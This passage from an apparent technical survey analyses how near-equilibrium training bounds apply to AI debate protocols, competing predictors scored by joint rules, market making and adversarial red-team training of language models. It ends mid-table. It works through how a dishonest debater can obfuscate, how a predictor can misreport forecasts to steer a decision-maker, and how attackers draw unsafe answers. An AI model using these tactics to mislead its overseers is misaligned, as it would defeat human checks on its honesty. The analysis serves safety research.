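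4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what this implies for the original claim. If Bob's new probabilities disagree with his earlier one, Alice gains on average in proportion to the disagreement, provided that she named its direction correctly. If she named the wrong direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim and the debate returns to step 2, with larger rewards.
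6. After d rounds, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities, and the largest reward depends on how far off his last estimate was.

Under these rules, obfuscation earns Alice little reward. When she presents her ten intervals, Bob can say that exactly one of them contains a factor and give each a 10% chance. His estimates imply that x is not prime, even though he hasn't found the factor. To earn a large reward, Alice would have to pick an interval where his estimate is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will probably pick an interval without a factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01.

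An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires a stable argument. A decomposition into sub-claims has stability parameter ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a small probability p of being wrong, the verdict on the main claim has at most probability ρp of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the verdict, so ρ is 4. If a claim depends on ten sub-claims all being true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 10.

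The 2026 correction changed this definition. The earlier version used the chance that a sub-claim is wrong given the others, but the main theorem didn't follow from that definition. The new version uses each sub-claim's overall chance of being wrong.

If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, Bob can beat the prover by doubting many sub-claims a little, so the protocol rejects some true answers. Rejecting them is safer than accepting false ones, but it limits what debate can be used for. Mathematical proofs are unstable because every step has to be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software. In the agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a model might begin by spelling out what a question means, and a mistake there could invalidate everything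 that follows.

### A gap of 2.4 millionths

In this subsection and the next, ε is a small error level that the designer chooses. By the theorem about equilibrium, if the equilibrium gap α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

The prover must be able to answer the question and every sub-claim that comes up, and its decompositions must be stable. Each of these two conditions may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

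If ρ = 4, the debate depth d is 5, and ε = 0.01, then ρ^(d+1) is 4,096. To guarantee 95% correctness, the equilibrium gap must be below 0.01/4,096, or about 2.4 millionths, on payoffs that run roughly from −1 to 1. Each of the two conditions may fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

The proof compares what Alice earns with what she could have earned by being honest. Here Δ is 1/ρ^(d+1), and p is the fraction of questions she answers wrongly.

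1. Some estimator would hold her average payoff to (1 − p)Δ, plus a small error η.
2. The actual Bob may do worse than this estimator by up to α, so Alice earns at most (1 − p)Δ + η + α.
3. An honest prover would earn at least (1 − 2ε)Δ against any estimator. The 2ε allows for questions on which one of the conditions fails.
4. Alice can't gain more than α by switching to honesty, so pΔ ≤ 2εΔ + η + 2α.

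In the theorem, η = εΔ and α < εΔ, so p < 5ε. The equilibrium gap contributes 2α/Δ to the error, as in the 2ε/Δ bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the result for a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads, but the same steps work for the ordinary equilibrium gap between two fixed policies, because the honest prover's payoff in step 3 doesn't depend on which estimator it faces.

The guarantee disappears quickly as the gap grows. In the example, if the gap were 0.00012, the bound would allow Alice to be wrong every time. She might still be right most of the time, but the theorem would no longer give any reason to think so.

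Step 1 also requires the trained network to be large enough to act as a good estimator. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, with a size on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of sub-claims per round and n is the length of the question. Size counts operations, each of which may query Alice's policy. With ten sub-claims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, and in the example 1/η² is about 170 billion. A network too small to act as this estimator might be unable to improve by switching to any other policy it can carry out. Its measured gap would then be close to zero, but the theorem wouldn't apply.

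The proof also doesn't show how to train the estimator, so training would have to find a good one some other way. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this procedure requires exponential computing power, and UK AISI suspects that no efficient substitute exists in general.

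### Why the reward gap shrinks with depth

Bob can hide a large error by spreading it across sub-claims. Suppose his estimate for the main claim is wrong by 40 percentage points. With ρ = 4, he can support it with sub-claim estimates that are each wrong by only 10 points, support those with estimates that are wrong by 2.5 points, and so on. After five rounds the error is about 0.04 points, and his estimates conflict with human judgement only at that stage.

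Bob must lose more from this small final error than he gained from the large one at the start, so the protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ in every round. Because the final reward is at most 1, the reward for the right answer at the start can be only 1/ρ^(d+1). Each extra level of depth divides both this reward and the tolerated equilibrium gap by ρ.

In naive recursive debate, Bob picks which sub-claim to challenge, and against an obfuscated argument he can only pick at random. With q sub-claims per round and d rounds, he reaches the flaw on average once in q^d debates, so honesty earns about 1/q^d more than lying. The table compares the two protocols for ρ = 4, ε = 0.01 and q = 10.

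| Depth | Reward gap, naive recursion | Reward gap, prover-estimator | Tolerated equilibrium gap, prover-estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/256 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 1/100,000 | 1/4,096 | 0.0000024 |
| 10 | 1/10 billion | 1/4.2 million | 0.0000000024 |

The new protocol does much better on deep arguments if ρ is well below q. But a reward gap that shrinks exponentially is still a serious obstacle to training, because ordinary noise in the rewards can easily hide the gap.

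### Making honesty a dominant strategy

In October 2026, three of the people who had corrected the stability definition published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The protocol covers the same class of problems, but it drops the estimator's probabilities and has Bob check claims at random in a carefully chosen way.

The method relies on a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if changing all of their truth values together would change the verdict. If each sub-claim is given a weight so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1, the fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. A decomposition has stability parameter ρ exactly when this sum is at most ρ.

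Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, which needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes every sensitive set weigh at least 1, and the weights add up to about 3.9. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false sub-claim. But if Alice relies on only 50 of the 99 papers, a single bad paper would overturn her claim. The weights then add up to 50, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of finding that paper.

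The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and states whether each is true. Her statements must imply her answer.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity. If it exceeds the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. After d rounds, a human judge checks the one claim that remains.

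An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can find a stable decomposition and answer all of its sub-claims. If her first answer is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another false claim, so she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a single run catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,024. At that rate, catching it with 99% probability takes about 4,700 runs.

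This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the prover-estimator theorem covers only the average over a set of questions. With an average guarantee of 95%, all the errors could be about one topic, but this guarantee makes lying risky on every topic. However, the equilibrium gap is still an average, so a model could lie about a topic that rarely comes up in training and lose almost no reward.

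### What a dominant strategy changes

Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice under these rules, so it is her best choice even against a weak opponent, and a badly trained Bob can't make an honest answer lose. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator that constrains a dishonest prover depends on that prover's policy, so Bob has to keep learning as Alice changes.

Bob is still needed to punish lies, because if he always picked a harmless sub-claim, lying would win as often as honesty. The protocol specifies all of his moves, and he doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false, so a developer could have ordinary software play Bob if the computation in step 2 is small enough. Only Alice would then need training, and the simpler ε/Δ bound would apply, where ε is again the equilibrium gap.

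Each run still gives a weak signal, because a lie can lower Alice's chance of winning by as little as 1/1,024. To keep wrong answers to 5%, training must bring her within about 0.00005 of the best achievable winning probability, or 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1. This requirement is about 40 times looser than the prover-estimator figure, but still very strict.

A developer could loosen the requirement further by using more runs. Suppose Alice gets her reward only if she wins all of 4,700 runs on the same question. An honest Alice still wins, while a liar wins at most 1% of the time, so the reward gap rises to 0.99 and the tolerated equilibrium gap to about 0.05. This requires 4,700 human judgements per question.

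The judgements would also have to be extremely reliable. The proof treats human judgement as correct by definition. If judges made a random error once in 1,000 checks, an honest Alice would win all 4,700 runs less than 1% of the time. Measuring her loss rate instead of requiring a perfect record would be fairer, but telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take many more runs.

No other set of rules can avoid this requirement under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues proved that if every step of the argument has sensitivity ρ or more, a judge who wants to be right with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d human judgements. For 99% reliability in the example, that means at least 1,004. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge. It assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and that the protocol can ask for human judgements but can't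 examine how they are made. To need fewer judgements, a protocol would have to use additional structure in the judgements or the argument.

Li and colleagues write that training for dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria. They report no training experiment to support this. A fixed opponent could plausibly make learning steadier, but a learner may improve very slowly if it sees a difference between honesty and lying only once in 1,000 runs.

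Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In their main protocols, a single prover convinces a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly, and the verifier spot-checks a few of the human judgements involved. This works if changing a small fraction of those judgements wouldn't change the result, which is a special case of the sensitivity condition. But the whole computation must be specified in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to split a claim during the debate. With only one model to train, the question of equilibrium between models doesn't arise, though the prover must still learn to carry out the computation and prove that it did so correctly.

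### How far low-regret learning gets

For protocols that do need two learners, regret bounds estimate how long training might take. But standard learning rules keep a probability for every action, which is impossible when a debater can write any text up to the length limit.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a debater can call on an oracle, a procedure that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. A strong language model might serve as a rough version of one. If the oracle always returns the exact best reply, an efficient learner's regret may have to grow like √N, where N is the number of possible actions. That is far too large when the actions are all possible texts. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, total regret over T rounds is at most on the order of √(T ln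 N).

The number of possible texts, N, is manageable because the bound depends only on its logarithm. For messages of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an average regret of 0.01 per round takes about 7 million rounds, and reaching a gap of 2.4 millionths takes on the order of 10^14. Training may go faster than this worst-case bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee a gap that small in any realistic number of rounds. The calculation also treats a debate as one message on one question, while a real policy has to cover every question and every turn.

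Like other regret bounds, the guarantee covers only the average iterate. The oracle is also a strong assumption, because obfuscated arguments are the cases where a debater can't find its best reply.

Chen and colleagues tried the idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both the debaters and the judge. They added noise to the scores that the debaters saw and randomness to the debaters' choice of words. The judge picked the right answer more often than in debates without either (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). They prompted the models without training them, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters reach an equilibrium through training.

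## What do competing predictors report when they are only near equilibrium?

When competing predictors are near equilibrium, their forecasts can be off by about the square root of the equilibrium gap. So the accuracy guaranteed by Hudson's joint scoring rules declines gradually as training falls short, but even a small gap allows fairly large errors. The gap also barely constrains forecasts about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, and the guarantee can fail altogether if one predictor knows much less than another.

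### Why a predictor may steer the decision

In performative prediction, a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route. Drivers who believe the app then fill up that route.

Forecasters are often scored by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast earns the highest expected score. One such rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An honest forecaster averages −0.69 on a fair coin and −0.33 on an event with a 90% chance, so more predictable events earn higher scores. This is harmless if the forecaster can't affect what happens, but a forecaster that can has a reason to make the world more predictable.

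A decision-maker can instead ask for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each available action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the correct answer then does not depend on the forecast, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. But the forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker picks.

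Hudson explains the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. If the predictor is honest about both, the decision-maker takes A, and the predictor's expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the predictor claims that A has only a 20% chance but is honest about B, the decision-maker takes B, so the false claim about A is never tested. The predictor's expected score is then 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.56, which is better than its score for honesty.

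Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single predictor advises a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best. Sometimes choosing at random would prevent it, but the decision-maker would have to give even terrible actions some chance. Rewarding the predictor according to how much the decision-maker likes the outcome would also work, but it requires writing down the decision-maker's preferences, which is one of the hard problems of AI alignment.

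### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rule gives each predictor its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* had used this kind of subtraction to reward the better forecasters in a group. In Hudson's setting, it also removes the reward for steering the decision-maker toward more predictable actions. If two honest predictors do this, both of their accuracy scores rise by the same amount, and the increases cancel.

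The main theorem concerns a decision-maker who judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, which Hudson calls the optimistic rule. The proof runs as follows:

1. An honest predictor expects a score of at least zero, because no forecast does better on average than the truth. The scores add up to zero, so at equilibrium every predictor expects exactly zero.
2. Suppose an exaggerated forecast makes some action look better than the best action really is, and the decision-maker takes it. Another predictor could tell the truth about that action without changing the decision, and would score above zero. So this is not an equilibrium.
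3. Suppose instead that a predictor understates the best action. Another predictor could describe it truthfully, which would get it chosen, and would again score above zero.

So at every equilibrium, all predictors are honest about the best action, and the decision-maker takes it. In the example, if both predictors claim that A has a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes B and both score zero. If one predictor switched to the truth, the decision-maker would take A and that predictor would outscore its rival by 0.22. The equilibrium gap is therefore 0.22, which gives training a clear signal.

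The way a competition rewards predictors affects what they report. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that if only the top scorer wins a prize, forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* reaches a similar conclusion about forecasters who want to beat a rival. Hudson's rule avoids this problem because it rewards the size of the lead. But a developer who trained several predictors and kept only the highest scorer could bring the problem back.

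### Errors grow like the square root of the gap

The Brier score is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and a predictor reports q + δ, its expected score is δ² lower than if it had reported q. Small errors therefore barely lower the expected score. An error of 10 percentage points lowers it by 0.01, and an error of 1 point lowers it by 0.0001.

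An equilibrium gap of 0.01 thus permits an error of 0.1 in a forecast, and making the error ten times smaller requires a gap 100 times smaller. The ε/Δ bound is awkward to apply here because the reward gap Δ between honesty and dishonesty is not fixed, but shrinks as the misstatement gets smaller.

Small errors in the forecasts can cause a larger loss in the decision. In the example with actions A and B, suppose both predictors report 37.5% for B and just under that for A. The decision-maker takes B, which halves the chance of the desired outcome. Each forecast is off by only 12.5 percentage points, so neither predictor could gain more than about 0.016 by correcting its report. In general, with two predictors, two outcomes and the optimistic rule, if neither predictor can gain more than ε by changing its report, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to 2√ε.

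| Equilibrium gap (Brier score) | Possible error in a forecast | Possible shortfall of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 0.0001 | 1 point | 2 points |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

This requirement is much easier to meet than the one in prover-estimator debate, where a gap of 0.00012 could make the theorem useless. But it can be too loose for rare disasters. A predictor that reports a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe whose true chance is 1% loses only 0.00008 under the Brier score. Under the log score it loses 0.014, about 170 times as much, so the choice of scoring rule matters a lot when small probabilities are important.

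### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

A forecast about an action that the decision-maker doesn't take has no effect on a predictor's score, so even at an exact equilibrium, predictors have only a limited reason to be honest about such actions. If one predictor is very wrong about action B, its rival can exaggerate B's chances enough to get it chosen. The rival's exaggerated forecast is less accurate than an honest one, but still more accurate than the other predictor's.

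This check catches only large errors. B's true chance is 25%, and a rival must report slightly more than 50% to get B chosen over A. Under the Brier score, the rival loses at least as much by exaggerating as it could gain from the error in any forecast for B between 0% and 50%, so all of these forecasts can remain at equilibrium. The log score penalizes extreme errors more heavily, so it rules out forecasts below about 8%.

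Such errors don't directly harm a decision-maker who only wants to pick the best action, but they matter if a developer uses the forecasts to train another model, for example by rewarding it for proposing actions with good predicted outcomes.

To solve this problem, Hudson considers a decision-maker who takes an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Any lie can then be tested, and the only equilibrium is complete honesty. But the rule fails when forecasts contain even slight errors. Two trained networks will almost never give exactly the same forecast, so they will disagree about nearly every action, and the choice will not depend on what the decision-maker wants.

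The optimistic rule and a rule that averages the forecasts are both much less sensitive to noise. If every forecast is within 1 percentage point of the truth, either rule picks an action at most 2 points worse than the best. But Hudson's theorem for the averaging rule covers only two predictors. With three or more, all of them may understate how good the best action is, so badly that no single predictor can get it chosen by telling the truth.

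As a compromise, a decision-maker can give every acceptable action some chance of being taken and never take the terrible ones. Under Hudson's conditions, all predictors are then honest at equilibrium about every action that might be taken. Predictors that are only near equilibrium may still misreport unlikely actions, because the incentive to be accurate about them is weak. If the decision-maker takes an action with probability r, an error of δ worsens the predictor's expected Brier score by only rδ². When r is 1%, a gap of 0.0001 in expected score permits an error of 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point for an action that the decision-maker always takes.

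### When one predictor knows less than the other

Hudson's theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson's post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains what goes wrong when one of them doesn't. If a rival knows nothing and gives every outcome the same probability, its score is the same whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the better-informed predictor's score doesn't change its incentives, so it has the same reason to steer the outcome as if it were alone.

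Suppose the ignorant rival reports 50% for both A and B, and the decision-maker averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes A and both predictors score zero. If the informed predictor claims A has a 20% chance, A's average falls to 35%, below B's average of 37.5%. The decision-maker then takes B, and the informed predictor outscores its rival by 0.13, the same amount the lone predictor gained from this lie.

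The rival could also gain 0.13 if it knew the truth about B. But if its network can't work out the truth, the pair's measured equilibrium gap may be small even while the informed predictor steers the decision. The same can happen with obfuscated arguments in debate. If the predictors are trained separately, one could also know more than the other for a time because it learns faster.

One possible remedy is to use two copies of the same model, which know the same things. This works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. A model that expected its copy to match every change it made would expect to score zero whatever it reported, so it would have no reason to be honest. Hudson's post describes getting models to reason in the required way as an open problem.

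The post also suggests that equally capable models might end up with similar beliefs, so that steering would rarely be worthwhile, but that this probably won't hold for sufficiently powerful models. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when predictors have private information, and became sceptical that one exists. One obstacle is that the decision-maker's choice reveals something about what the other predictors reported. Hudson conjectures that predictors who repeatedly publish forecasts would come to agree, but hasn't ruled out that they would mislead each other in the early rounds.

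### Hudson's toy experiments

Hudson tested the rule in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated decision-maker had random preferences and chose actions at random, with a higher probability of choosing those whose forecasts it preferred. Training took into account how each forecast changed the decision, so the predictors could learn to influence it.

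Hudson used two versions of zero-sum training. In the "exact" version, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same network, and trained each against the other.

Without either form of zero-sum training, the predictors became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With either form, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

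Hudson then tried to remove steering from networks that had already learned it. The dropout version reduced steering faster and by more than removing the reward for steering did. Hudson suggests that small disagreements gave the predictor with the more accurate forecast an incentive to get its action chosen, which helped training escape bad forecasts. Small differences between predictors can therefore be useful, although large differences in knowledge bring back the incentive to steer.

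These results are encouraging but limited. The exact version produces nearly the same training updates as an environment where forecasts can't affect decisions, so its success doesn't show that two independently trained predictors would approach an equilibrium. In both versions, one network produces the competing forecasts, so they draw on the same knowledge. Choosing actions at random also gives every action some chance of being tested, although Hudson found no major change when only actions with above-median predicted results could be chosen. The experiments measured accuracy and the decision-maker's results, but they didn't show how either depends on the equilibrium gap.

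### When there are no separate actions to ask about

Sometimes a forecaster has to give a single forecast that affects its own outcome, such as the chance of a bank run. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people react to it. They show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point.

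For example, suppose the true chance of a bank run is 30% plus half the published forecast. A forecast of 60% is a fixed point and has an expected Brier score of −0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 80% and has an expected score of −0.20. The best-scoring forecast is wrong by 20 points and makes the bank run more likely.

In simulations of 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecasts differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.100 on average (the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities). For questions with two outcomes, some scoring rules can make this error as small as desired, but the penalty for a given error then varies enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every world where the forecast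 has a given degree of influence.

In this case, perfect optimisation gives worse forecasts than a more short-sighted method, in which the developer repeatedly retrains the forecaster on the latest results as though its forecasts had not influenced them. With this method, the forecasts in the example go from 100% to 80%, 70% and 65%, and approach 60%.

But retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose a health authority imposes restrictions whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and the restrictions always prevent it. Every forecast is then wrong, because a high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a model of this kind, in which a predictor retrained on the latest result alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1.

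A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data that its own deployment produced. In the outbreak example, no single model is stable. In other settings a stable model exists but is PPAD-hard to compute, meaning it is at least as hard to find as an equilibrium in a general game. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by picking a model at random from the whole training run for each use. They proved that this mixture is stable to within the average regret per round, however people react to the forecasts. For the convex loss functions they study, the gap from exact stability shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

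Like other regret results, this one covers the average over training rather than the last model. It also does not guarantee that individual forecasts are accurate. In the outbreak example, a forecaster retrained on all past results ends up close to 50%, and outbreaks happen about half the time. No fixed forecast would have scored better on that record. But a forecast just above 50% guarantees no outbreak, and a forecast at or just below 50% guarantees an outbreak, so every individual forecast is wrong by about 50 points.

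Stability also compares models on data already collected, so it doesn't count what a model could gain by changing people's behaviour. This makes stability easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can test whether a model is stable using only the data that this model produces, whereas confirming that it is the best overall requires knowing what would happen after deploying every alternative.

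In the outbreak example, conditional forecasts would be far more useful, because a forecaster could correctly predict no outbreak with restrictions and an outbreak without them. Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring a forecaster on an unbiased estimate of how far its forecast is from the probabilities that result. Every correct forecast then gets the same score, however predictable the outcome. Hudson's rule achieves this by subtracting the score of an honest rival. If such an estimate is available, a developer needs only one predictor and doesn't have to worry about whether several reach equilibrium.

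### Predicting where an argument will end

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed using competition to predict a person's considered opinion. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. A predictor states the probability that a person will answer yes at the end of the process.
2. An adversary presents an argument meant to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that forecast.
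3. The predictor updates its forecast, and the steps repeat until the forecasts stop changing.

The developer then deploys the predictor and discards the adversary. The idea comes from prediction markets, where a price isn't yet stable if a trader could profit by revealing information that changes it. A stable forecast should therefore already account for every argument that could change the person's mind.

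That conclusion depends on the adversary having found those arguments, because a stable forecast is evidence only about the arguments the adversary can produce. Suppose the predictor forecasts 70%, and one argument would lower the person's estimate to 20%, but the adversary hasn't learned to make it. The forecasts stop changing at 70% and training looks finished, but the missing argument leaves the wrong answer in place, as in the vacation debate.

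The forecasts may also never settle if the adversary can always find something to say that changes the person's mind, even when the current answer is correct. The person's final opinion can also be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself to expose lies.

The method also requires both models to optimize only for their reward at the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could collect more reward by releasing its information in tiny pieces, and stopping early would then leave out whatever it had not yet released. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models that trade on claims. It also relies on short-sighted traders, and on repeated trading to bring prices towards equilibrium.

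## What does adversarial training guarantee while better attacks remain?

At an exact equilibrium, adversarial training can guarantee a safe answer to every prompt. Near equilibrium, it can still guarantee that unsafe answers are rare, but only if the equilibrium gap accounts for every possible attacker. Developers can measure the gap only against the attackers they have. In tests on language models and Go-playing programs, other attackers often beat defenders that had held up well against their training opponents.

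### A theorem about every prompt

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam method, the reward model scores unsafe responses −1 and safe responses between 0 and 1. In their theorem, every response is safe at equilibrium because the defender can always refuse everything and average at least 0, and the attacker can always keep sending any prompt that draws an unsafe answer.

The theorem covers even prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, which makes it much stronger than a test on known attacks. However, a defender that refuses everything also satisfies it, so the hard part is staying safe while remaining useful. Liu and colleagues compared their method with another that almost eliminated harmful answers but reduced compliance with harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4% in one test. Their own training includes harmless requests and penalises the defender for refusing them.

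Liu and colleagues note that their theorem leaves open whether training reaches an equilibrium and covers only the safety score. The actual training also rewards correct formatting and attacks that keep the original request's intent. These extra rewards don't cancel between the players, so the full game isn't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues interpret them as soft versions of rules about which policies are allowed. If the rules were strict, the payoff would still be zero-sum and, they argue, the theorem would apply unchanged.

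That last step needs more support. The defender must not refuse harmless requests, so it can't refuse everything. The proof then needs another permitted policy that averages at least 0, such as refusing only the harmful requests. A defender that can't recognise a well-disguised harmful request may have no such policy. The attacker's option has a similar problem, because an attacker that must sometimes send harmless requests can't send the bad prompt every time.

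### A best response to each prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) points out that if the defender's answers vary, the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the best answer to the attacker's hardest prompt scores 0.2, while on some easier prompt a good answer scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1. The defender could answer the easier prompt unsafely 40% of the time and well otherwise, averaging 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to that prompt, so this can be an equilibrium.

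They therefore ask for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has some safe answer, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0, so the best answer to any prompt also scores at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a worse answer, it could raise its average score by replacing that answer with the best one. At equilibrium, every answer it gives therefore scores at least 0, and each one is safe individually, rather than only on average.

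Training doesn't directly enforce this stronger condition. Wen and colleagues alternate between training the defender against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed defender. Each defender update uses only prompts that the current attacker has written, so how the defender handles other prompts depends on how well its training generalises.

### What a small gap allows

Suppose every safe answer scores 0 and every unsafe answer scores −1, so the value of the game is 0. By the 2ε bound, a defender from an ε-equilibrium averages at least −2ε against any attacker. One possible attacker sends the defender's worst prompt every time. If the defender answers that prompt unsafely with probability p, it averages −p, so

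p ≤ 2ε.

A gap of 0.01 therefore allows unsafe answers to the worst prompt up to 2% of the time. If an attacker can make 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one unsafe answer can reach 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a gap of at most about 0.00005 for 100 tries, and at most about 5 billionths for a million.

The rate p is the defender's failure rate in training plus the increase the best attacker could still achieve. For example, suppose the defender fails on 1% of training attacks and on 2% of attempts with its worst prompt. The defender could gain 0.01 by refusing everything, and the attacker could gain 0.01 by switching to the worst prompt, so the gap is 0.01. A developer can read the training failure rate from the logs, but must find the best attack to measure how much the attacker could still gain.

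The bound is also much weaker if safe answers can score more than 0. With a value of 0 and a gap of 0.01, the defender must average at least −0.02 on every prompt. If its good answers score 1, it can do so while answering a prompt unsafely 51% of the time. Approximate subgame perfection avoids this problem. If the defender is within 0.01 of a best response on every prompt, and unsafe answers score at least 1 less than the best answer, it answers each prompt unsafely at most 1% of the time.

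These figures hold only if the gap accounts for every possible attacker. Suppose a developer trains 20 new attackers against the finished defender, and the best one gets unsafe answers 2% of the time. The measured gap is 0.01. If some prompt that none of them found gets an unsafe answer 90% of the time, the true gap is 0.89. A small measured gap is evidence about attacks that similar training would find, but it does not bound the success of other attacks.

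### Dropping the zero-sum form

In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy and the defender less robust. In its method, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns reward when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so neither player benefits from gibberish.

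The drawback is that the 2ε bound no longer applies. Training doesn't push an attacker to find failures that earn it no reward, so some of these could remain even at equilibrium.

AdvGame also penalises each model for drifting away from its original version. In an idealised setting where the models can assign any probabilities, this penalty produces exactly one equilibrium, but the equilibrium defender never completely stops giving answers that the original model might have given. By the standard formula for this kind of penalty, at the strength AdvGame uses, the odds of an unsafe answer fall by a factor of about 22,000 if the judge prefers a safe answer to it 73% of the time, but only by a factor of 20 if the judge prefers the safe answer 57% of the time. In the second case, a defender that originally gave the two answers equally often would still give the unsafe one about 5% of the time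 at an exact equilibrium.

AdvGame's ablations suggest that training the attacker helps. When the attacker learned only the required output format and didn't improve its attacks, the attack success rate on one set of adversarial prompts was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the full method. On another set, the rates were much closer, at 5.1% and 4.7%. The choice of judge mattered more. Scoring answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs raised the rate on the first set to 30.8%, even though the rewards recorded during training looked better.

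### How the trained defenders perform

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models, but first trains the attacker alone. Its method, AdvGRPO, then alternates between updating the attacker and updating the defender. Without the initial attacker training, the defender easily blocks the weak early attacks and dominates the game. A small gap in such a run might only mean that the attacker never learned to attack well.

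All four methods have results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts from WildGuardTest, a fixed test set, that drew a harmful answer before and after training. The last column gives the highest attack success rate against the trained defender in other safety tests.

| Method | Before training | After training | Highest in other tests |
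|---|---|---|---|
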